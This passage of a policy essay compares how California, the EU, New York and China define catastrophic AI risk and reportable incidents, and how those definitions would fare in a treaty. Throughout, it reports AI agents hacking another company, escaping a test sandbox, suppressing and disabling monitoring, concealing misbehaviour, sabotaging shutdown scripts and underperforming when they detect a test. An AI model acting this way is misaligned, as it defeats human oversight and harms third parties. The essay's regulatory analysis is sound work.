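The deception clause is the only one that requires no actual harm, and it is the hardest to apply, partly because it is unclear whether escaping from a sandbox counts as deception. A prisoner who climbs through a hole in the fence hasn't deceived the guards unless he also hides his escape, for example by leaving a dummy in his bed. Boone quotes the Attorney General accusing OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". That accusation is general, whereas the clause would require evidence that these particular agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so on its account the clause wouldn't cover them.

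The exclusion for evaluations is sensible, because developers deliberately tempt their models to deceive them and would have a reason to test less if they had to report every deception that resulted. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. A test of hacking skill has a different purpose, so the exclusion shouldn't apply if a model deceives its developer during one. The company might answer that it had removed the safeguards to see what the model would do, and that the test was therefore designed to elicit whatever the model did.

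The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't specify the baseline. Hundreds of agents attacking another company for days without the developer's knowledge would be strong evidence that the risk was higher than the developer had believed. The same attack might be only weak evidence that the risk had increased since the previous model, because that model might have been able to do it too.

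Another OpenAI disclosure may fit this clause better. The Attorney General noted that in early October the company reported that its internally deployed agents "were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring", in Boone's words. If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply, and the remaining question would be how much it showed about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's researchers only established that an agent could do it, there was probably no incident to report.

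### What the state concluded

California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Constantin recounts that Politico also reported that the incident fell outside the existing disclosure and enforcement rules.

It is less clear how officials dealt with the deception clause, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services' public page on how to file them, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, doesn't mention the case. For the other three clauses, officials needed to know little more than that the attack had injured nobody and had cost far less than $1 billion. The case is therefore decent evidence that officials can apply the casualty requirements consistently, but almost no evidence of whether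 they could agree on the deception clause, which requires judgment.

In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The front page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, general laws that long predate frontier AI. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents" it knew about and of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has cooperated with the Attorney General's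 office.

No court has yet decided who is right. But less than a year after California's incident-reporting law took effect, the state was using subpoenas to find out what incidents had happened.

SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so wider wording alone would not have solved this. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, but the law sets no minimum standard for monitoring, so a company that monitors its models badly will discover and report incidents late. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked "undetected for months" to hack other companies. Victims can also file reports, and Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. However, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public.

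### The same facts under EU law

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
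- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition is much wider than California's. It sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage, and it covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. If the agents took personal data from Hugging Face, a regulator could argue that the attack led to a breach of data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right in EU law. The loss or corruption of valuable data might also count as serious harm to property, though the Act doesn't specify how much harm is serious.

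The EU's Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. They run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the Code has four tiers based on the type of harm. SB 53 has only two, based on whether anyone is in imminent danger, although CSIS describes both as tiered by severity. The table compares the Code's deadlines with California's rules, leaving out the deception clause.

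| Type of incident | First report under the EU Code | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if it also causes injury in one of the listed ways or catastrophic harm |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Only if it also causes injury in one of the listed ways or catastrophic harm |
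| Death | 10 days | Yes, if it results from loss of control or from unauthorized access to weights |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | Bodily injury with the same causes; otherwise only catastrophic harm |

The Hugging Face attack appears to belong in the Code's five-day tier. But the Act's definition of a serious incident lists certain harms, not cyberattacks as such, so a company could argue that a break-in that caused none of those harms didn't qualify and had no reporting deadline. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

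The bigger problem in the EU is that OpenAI had not released the models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before the developer places them on the market. On a literal reading, a new model in internal testing is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so its developer has no duty to report what the model does.

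The attack could still be a reportable incident if OpenAI developed the models involved from one already on sale in Europe, because the Commission treats a developer's further work on a released model as part of the same model. The Attorney General's complaint describes the agents as running on "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models. If those versions came from a new training run, the attack probably isn't reportable, although the harm to Hugging Face was the same either way. Even if OpenAI did have to report the attack, the Commission could not yet have fined it for failing to, because its power to fine these developers began on August 2.

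### New York and the wording that two states gave up

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in effect in July 2026, and it would not have required anyone to report the break-ins even if it had been. As amended, it uses almost the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than SB 53's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

By contrast, the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a safety incident to include a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", as well as a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it didn't have to injure anyone. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified. OpenAI might have argued that its testers had requested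 the hacking, but it could hardly have denied that its controls had failed.

New York's legislators dropped this wording when they adopted California's terms. California's vetoed SB 1047 had earlier contained nearly the same list and also required a report within 72 hours.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. According to Pho, he said after the Hugging Face attack that it was a mistake to pass over SB 1047 for a narrower law. He has a strong case, at least on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have covered near misses, when a report is most useful because there is still time to prevent the injury. Its wording would have left room for dispute, though, because a company could deny that an event had "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm.

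### Proposals to amend SB 53

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin reports that on August 21, 2026, it became the first major AI laboratory to ask California to strengthen the law. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It would define such incidents as model behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

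The monitoring duty would be an improvement, because it would close the gap that lets a developer report late by failing to look for incidents. The proposed definition is less satisfactory. It covers the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" extends it to failed attempts, but it seems to require both a bypass of security and a threat to confidential information. It might therefore exclude an agent that broke into a company and deleted its records without reading them, or one that used another company's computers for its own work, which the Attorney General says OpenAI's agents were doing in the weeks before the attack. It would also exclude an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, because no third party would be involved.

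Newsom took a broader approach in his executive order of September 18. He asked for recommendations on updating the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large frontier developers had recently reported. This is the closest the state has come to officially admitting in writing that the definition was too narrow. The order was needed because SB 53's annual review does not cover this definition. In November, the experts recommended that the state "expand safety incident reporting", in the words of the governor's announcement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

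*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two major bills that legislators introduced on December 7. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. It would lower the compute threshold to 10^25, place outside evaluators inside the companies and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, as a catastrophic risk. Two of its sections deal with critical safety incidents. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes much further and would limit the computing power companies can devote to using AI for AI research. The Attorney General is co-sponsoring both bills.

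Both bills are at the start of the legislative process. Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, expects its authors to fix technical problems in the draft. If AB 1 passes in 2027 on the usual timetable, its rules will take effect about a year and a half after the Hugging Face attack. Making it effective immediately would require a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Whether repair is a good enough answer

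People who think the law can define dangerous AI can reasonably reply that first versions of laws often have gaps, and that California noticed this one quickly. Within two months of OpenAI's announcement, both the company and the governor had called for changes. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to achieve. If a first law is meant to produce evidence for a better one, a definition that fails publicly and is then corrected has partly served that purpose.

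But SB 53 didn't produce the evidence in this case. OpenAI disclosed the incident without any legal duty to, and Hugging Face knew about it anyway. If a victim never noticed a break-in, or if a model disabled monitoring inside the company that built it, the public might never hear of it. Legislators would then lack some of the evidence they need to find the gap in the law's definition, and nobody would call for a better one.

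SB 1047 contained suitable wording for this kind of event two years before the attack, so its drafters had anticipated a new kind of incident fairly well. This supports the argument that dangerous AI can be defined, but not the argument that governments will agree on the definition. Newsom vetoed the bill that contained the wider wording, New York's legislators gave theirs up for the sake of a common standard, and California's leaders returned to the question only after AI agents had broken into a real company.

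## What China's rules define instead

As of December 2026, no binding Chinese rule on AI safety appears to define a frontier model or a catastrophic AI risk. The binding rules apply to AI services offered to the public and mostly concern what those services generate. Chinese officials and experts write about biological weapons and AI escaping human control, in places more directly than California's legislators did, but in guidance that does not bind companies.

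China's new export controls on AI may be an exception. Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese policy, *AI Safety in China*, covered them in October. Governments often write export controls in terms of technical performance, so these may single out advanced models. But they would determine what can leave China, not what a developer must do about a dangerous model at home.

### Services offered to the public

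The main binding rule is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023. In China Law Translate's English version, the Measures apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. They define generative AI technology as models and related technologies with "the ability to generate content such as texts, images, audio, or video". The definition covers a hobbyist's poem generator as well as DeepSeek's best model. The Measures set no threshold for training compute, revenue or capability.

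The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with 10^27 operations and lets only its own researchers use it. The model would be a frontier model under California's test, but the Interim Measures would not apply to it. They would apply to a travel agency's small public chatbot, which would not be a frontier model under California's test.

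Article 17 imposes heavier duties on providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" ("public opinion attributes" in other translations). They must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures don't define the phrase, which comes from older internet rules that applied it to forums, chat groups, livestreams and other places where people express opinions or organise. A general chatbot would plausibly qualify because it could explain a political scandal to millions of people or help them draft a petition, but it is less clear whether a tool that removes backgrounds from photos would.

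The phrase works somewhat like the compute threshold in American and European law, because it determines which services get closer attention. But it is a proxy for influence over the public, and whether it applies doesn't depend on a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

Article 14 of the Measures also requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also report users who use the service illegally. The article sets no minimum harm, so on its face one illegal answer is enough to require a report. It covers escapes much less well. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That account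 describes no illegal content or illegal use, so Article 14 would probably not have required a report. China's general laws on network security might require one if an escaped model damaged somebody's systems.

### Harm with a pass mark

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, first told providers what a security assessment would treat as unsafe in February 2024, when it issued its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. An English translation is available as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

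The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard as a recommended one, so it is not binding in itself. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company that wants the authorities to accept its filing therefore has a strong reason to meet the standard.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

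| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; harming the national image; promoting terrorism; violence and obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
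| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health; defamation; invading privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that cannot help the user | 20 |

A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and update it at least once a month. A tester samples the model's answers, and at least 90% of those sampled must contain none of the risks.

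The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so the provider chooses the topics of the other 870. If a tester asked all 2,000 questions, a model that gave prohibited answers to all 50 questions on subversion and acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.5% and pass.

That model would probably fail a separate test of refusals. The provider must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. It must also keep at least 500 that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider can't meet the standard by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

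The rules also limit training data. If a sample shows that more than 5% of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. After filtering, a manual check of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images, must find at least 96% of them acceptable. An automated check of at least a tenth of the data must find at least 98% acceptable.

This meets the second test of definability, that somebody can measure the facts, better than anything in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A provider can run the test before releasing the model, and regulators and outside evaluators can use the same method. None of them has to guess how many people might attempt an attack.

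The standard does less well on the first test, which is whether different readers would sort cases the same way. The 90% figure is exact, but somebody has to decide whether each answer harms the national image, and two careful raters could disagree about a frank answer on air pollution. Providers have to write their own criteria for identifying each risk, much as American developers write their own capability thresholds. Four of the 31 risks are catch-alls, such as "other commercial violations".

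None of the 31 items on the list mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. A rater could count instructions for making a nerve agent as content that endangers national security or that other laws prohibit, but the list does not require providers to ask their models about nerve agents.

A pass rate would be the wrong measure for that danger. It suits harms that are individually small and frequent, such as biased remarks, where halving the frequency roughly halves the harm. A model that gave a workable recipe for a nerve agent in one of every hundred answers would score 99%, yet a user could get the recipe by asking repeatedly. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's Cyber Range, tend to measure the model's best performance instead.

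It is also unclear how closely companies follow the standard. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft it, so they should understand it. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates these documents, doubts that firms rushing to release new models will always comply.

### Weapons and loss of control in the guidance

China discusses catastrophic danger mostly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has revised the framework every September since 2024 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

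The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), already covered weapons and loss of control. It warned that AI could greatly reduce "the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is arguably a better description of the danger than California's "expert-level assistance", because it refers to the person being helped. It also covers acquiring a weapon, which California's clause on creation and release omits. But TC260 didn't specify how large a reduction matters or how to measure it.

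TC260 also recommended registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", but it gave no number for that threshold. This is the closest the framework's first version came to defining a frontier model. Two years later, no binding rule on AI safety seems to have set a number.

Version 2.0 followed on September 15, 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as nonbinding guidance that could preview later standards and perhaps regulations. The guidance warns that extremists and terrorists might use AI systems to retrieve dangerous knowledge about weapons, and it recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training. To guard against loss of control, it recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.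 It also describes a scenario, summarised by The Straits Times, in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power.

Chinese commentary on version 2.0 was blunter than most American legislation. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, published in the official Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) described one aim as avoiding "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development". Neither California's statute nor the EU's AI Act defines a risk to human survival as a separate category.

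The framework uses "loss of control" for several things. In the 2024 version, it can mean that a self-driving car or a diagnostic system fails because somebody misused or attacked it. The 2025 version also uses it for the spread of knowledge about weapons and for AI that escapes its operators. A negotiator who found the phrase in a Chinese document and in SB 53 could easily think the two texts agreed when they concerned different events.

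Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 expected each industry's regulators to adapt it. Two of the three factors concern use, so the laboratory whose researchers keep a 10^27 model to themselves would rate high for intelligence but low for scale of use, although some of the worst accidents could start there. The factors also have no fixed weights, a weakness they share with the EU's criteria for designating models.

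TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current version, keeps those three factors and describes what models have done much more concretely. It refers to reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation into real external systems to improve their scores. The last of these closely resembles the July attack on Hugging Face. TC260 also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task might decide by itself to launch a cyberattack, which could cause a large incident without warning.

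TC260's guidance therefore described the kind of event that California's definition of a critical safety incident had just missed. But California can fine a company for failing to report a qualifying incident, while a Chinese company does not break any law merely by ignoring TC260's guidance.

Version 3.0 mentions catastrophic AI risk by name in its opening principles, where TC260 calls for active study of norms for dealing with it that could gain consensus. This suggests the committee regards those norms as unfinished. The general principles set no threshold of casualties, damage or capability at which a risk becomes catastrophic.

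### New rules in 2026

China did change several binding rules on AI in 2026, but in other areas. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, added a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China found that the clause created no new duties for developers. The government also issued rules on ethics reviews and on AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the companion rules require parental consent for children under 14 and ban virtual partners for minors.

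The companion rules contain fixed numbers, which the governance framework lacks. According to a University of Cologne commentary, a provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a service, makes a major technical change, or reaches 1,000,000 registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These user thresholds are clear and easy for a provider to check. They would make sense for a harm such as emotional dependence, which grows with the number of users, but they would not identify a dangerous model that only ten people use.

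The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other authorities issued in May come closer to SB 53's subject. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Chinese guidelines generally carry less legal weight than formal measures. The reported provisions also don't specify how serious a loss of control must be, or what harm must follow, before a duty applies.

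Work on standards is moving in the same direction. A 90-page report on agent safety from a major standards body identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a less ambitious, state-led project to test models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

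In November, China's economic planning agency said it was preparing safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises reports by Bloomberg and others, found no draft text or timetable. If the standards cover development, they could close the gap for models that a company never releases.

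### Whether China is regulating the same danger

One interpretation is that China shares the Western concern about catastrophic risk and is moving toward rules on it. The framework's language has become more specific each year. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion published by a Stanford University project, calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The following month, a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

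China has also turned guidance into rules quickly before. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out its first framework four months after the framework's release, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Given this record, a Chinese standard with a real threshold for dangerous capabilities could appear within a year or two of a decision to write one.

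The other interpretation is that Chinese law regulates something else. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they did not expect that order to change. The 31 risks in the national standard support this view, as does the government's choice of instruments. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that after its rules on generative AI the CAC "has not rushed to issue new hard laws" and has kept its influence through the framework instead.

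Chinese institutions also appear to rank these dangers lower than the framework's language suggests. AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that control of very advanced AI could be lost, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. China's official white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but left out cyber misuse and AI's other links to weapons of mass destruction. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the Chinese government had put AI safety on its agenda but had not made up its mind.

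When Chinese officials describe a frontier model as dangerous, they may mean a foreign one. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. American officials could say much the same about Chinese models. Both governments worry about cyberattacks, but that worry could lead each to regulate the other's companies more strictly than its own.

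The second interpretation describes the law in force more accurately. The first may well be right about where the law is going, since officials have little reason to keep refining their description of a danger they don't believe in. But a scholar's draft or a planned standard can't show how a definition works. At least three groups of Chinese legal scholars have written model AI laws, and an earlier issue of AI Safety in China judged that the government was still considering an AI law but did not treat it as urgent.

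The OECD.AI article on red lines counted China's rules among the foundations for an international agreement. The rules are reasonable evidence that a government can write a measurable test for a harm it cares about and persuade companies to help design the test. But the harm is mostly unwelcome content, and much of the list is specific to China's political system. It includes harm to the national image, which few democracies would accept as a safety risk in a treaty.

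The guidance is evidence that Chinese experts recognise several of the same catastrophic dangers as their American and European counterparts, which makes a conversation about definitions possible. But it doesn't show that they have worked out how to draft a legal definition of catastrophic risk, because no Chinese regulator has had to decide whether a particular model or incident met one. China apparently has no enacted definition that its delegates could propose at a treaty conference. That could make agreement easier, since they would have no wording of their own to defend, but they would also have no experience of enforcing the wording they accepted.

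## From a duty to disclose to a treaty obligation

If a company misjudges whether SB 53 covers its model, it will usually publish a report it didn't have to, or fail to publish one it did. A government that made the same mistake about a treaty could give up a technology it had a right to keep, or a rival could accuse it of building a forbidden one. Governments would therefore fight much harder over the definitions, even if the treaty used the same words as SB 53.

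### What a mistake costs

The penalties under SB 53 are small for the companies concerned. In AGORA's copy of the law, only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so they seem to face no civil penalty under it for ignoring their duties.

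New York's fines reach $3 million for repeat violations. Under the text from the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The penalty for violating this apparent ban is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, and the company can end the violation by filing the statement.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have more force because the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market since August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But a company whose model enters the top tier can normally keep selling it while evaluating and managing the risks.

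Drafters of a disclosure duty can accept some vagueness because errors have minor consequences. If the word "material" covers a harmless risk, a developer writes a few unnecessary pages. In a prohibition, the same error would take a harmless model off the market or stop a government from building it.

The consequences of a label also affect how honestly people apply it. OpenAI labelled GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity on ambiguous evidence and released it with extra safeguards. If that label had barred release, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to conclude from the same tests that the model was not "High". A government would have an even stronger reason if its armed forces wanted the model.

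### Europe's experience with bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the closest provision in these laws to a treaty prohibition. It originally banned eight practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The bans show how much explanation a prohibition needs once companies have to obey it, although they don't concern weapons or loss of control.

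Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the ban on manipulation as covering subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

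Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely pensioner that it will miss him if he cancels his subscription, so he keeps paying €30 a month. Lawyers could disagree about whether the chatbot appreciably impaired his decision and whether €360 a year is significant harm.

To help with such cases, the Commission published *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines are 140 pages long, according to heise online's *AI Act in practice*. They became available in all the EU's official languages only on July 29, 2025, four days before authorities could start enforcing the bans. Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, still advises in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

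The guidelines do make the bans clearer. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that they split each ban into conditions that must all be met. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they also clarify that a system can manipulate people even if no human intends to deceive them. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as long as the system's aims and workings are explained.

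The Commission borrowed its interpretation of "material distortion of behaviour" from EU consumer protection law. It could do so because the member states share a body of consumer law and a court that interprets it. The United States and China share neither, so treaty negotiators would have to write out much of what the Commission could borrow.

The Act regulates "putting into service" an AI system. Under the guidelines, this includes in-house development, but the Act excludes development and testing before a system reaches the market. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this contradiction needs clarification. A treaty on dangerous models would need to make clear from the start whether it covers unreleased models, because OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face.

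By early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement. Responsibility for enforcing them is also spread across different regulators. A draft Irish law, for example, would divide it among several bodies, including the central bank and the workplace, media and data protection regulators. It is therefore too early to tell whether 140 pages of guidance will lead different regulators to the same conclusions.

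The EU's July 2026 amendment added two more bans to the Act, which since December 2 has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Few prohibitions are less controversial, yet the final text describes the banned circumstances in more detail than either the Council or the Parliament had proposed, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's guidelines do not cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out.

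Much of the extra detail concerns when a company may not put such a system on the market. The prohibition applies if producing these images is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design or capabilities make the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

This is probably the most useful wording in Article 5 for a treaty, because it combines what a system can do with how well its developer has safeguarded it. Negotiators could try the same structure for weapons, for example by banning the release of a model if its safeguards are inadequate and its capabilities make working instructions for a nerve agent a foreseeable and reproducible result. Testers could check reproducibility by asking the model for the instructions repeatedly.

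They would have more trouble deciding whether the instructions worked. An inspector can recognise a banned image by looking at it, but a recipe for a nerve agent may contain an error that only a skilled chemist would notice. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, adds that the effectiveness of weapons advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

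### Who settles a dispute

Vague terms can work in domestic law partly because someone has the authority to settle what they mean. In the EU, the Court of Justice has the final word, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states. In New York, an office of the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. In California, the Attorney General can sue a company, and a judge will decide what "expert-level assistance" means if the case depends on it.

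These institutions have limits. The Commission had 36 staff in its model evaluation unit when its new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first test of those powers, so the Commission has little experience using them. But a company that loses its case has to comply or leave the market.

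A treaty may have no court that can settle disputes over its obligations. International courts can generally hear a case against a state only with its consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. If a treaty doesn't create its own way of settling disputes, each government will interpret its own obligations.

Governments would then interpret the text more strictly for their rivals than for themselves. Suppose a treaty bans models that carry out cyberattacks with "no meaningful human oversight". Country A has an officer review its hacking agents once a week and considers this meaningful oversight. But when it discovers that Country B does the same, it calls B's review a formality. The wording allows both interpretations, and neither country will reveal enough about its operations to prove its case.

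Companies read rules in their own favour too, as OpenAI did when the Midas Project accused it of breaking its framework, but OpenAI can't also rule on whether it complied.

The Commission's 30% margin of error for compute estimates is reasonable for companies that keep imperfect records, but it could become a loophole in a treaty. Under a treaty that capped training at 10^26 operations with the same margin, a government could use 1.28 × 10^26 every time and declare 9.9 × 10^25, and its declaration would be within the permitted error.

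### Which parts would transfer

The compute threshold would transfer best to a treaty because it doesn't depend on local law and engineers in different countries can do the same arithmetic. The parties would still need common rules on what to count, which the EU and California lack, and a way to check each other's totals.

A compute threshold would also be more divisive as a cap. A country with few chips and efficient training methods would lose less from a cap than a country with many chips, so the level chosen would affect the balance of power between them.

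The revenue test would work badly in a treaty because it would exempt defence ministries' laboratories, which have no revenue and are the developers that other governments fear most. A treaty could omit the test and let each government decide how to treat its small companies.

Capability thresholds set by developers suit a law that requires companies to publish their standards and keep to them. Under a treaty, Chinese officials would have to accept a threshold that an American company had chosen and could revise, and American officials would have to do the same for a Chinese company. Letting each government set its own threshold would be no better, because a government could set it just above its best model's capabilities. Negotiators would have to set the threshold in the treaty or create a technical body to set it. The negotiators or that body would then have to answer the questions about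 experts, tasks and baselines that California's legislators left to companies.

California's casualty threshold could trigger consultation between governments. They might agree to inform one another whenever an AI incident had killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, which they could establish by counting casualties. The threshold would work much less well as the basis for a ban, because the parties would have to agree in advance on how likely an AI system was to cause that many casualties.

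Another problem with the dollar figure is that it doesn't adjust for the size of a country's economy. A $1 billion loss is less than half an hour of output for the United States, but a fifth of a year's output for a country with a $5 billion economy. Small countries would reasonably ask for a lower figure or a percentage of output.

The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" would do the most damage if a treaty copied it. It makes sense in California, because a US state has little power to regulate the federal government. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and New York's definition of a "person" includes only nongovernmental bodies. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

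A treaty binds governments, so an exemption for their own "lawful" activities could exclude most of what the treaty was meant to control. If "lawful" referred to each country's own law, a government could exempt a project by authorising it. If it referred to international law, the exemption would have no effect, because an activity that broke the treaty would be unlawful and so not exempt.

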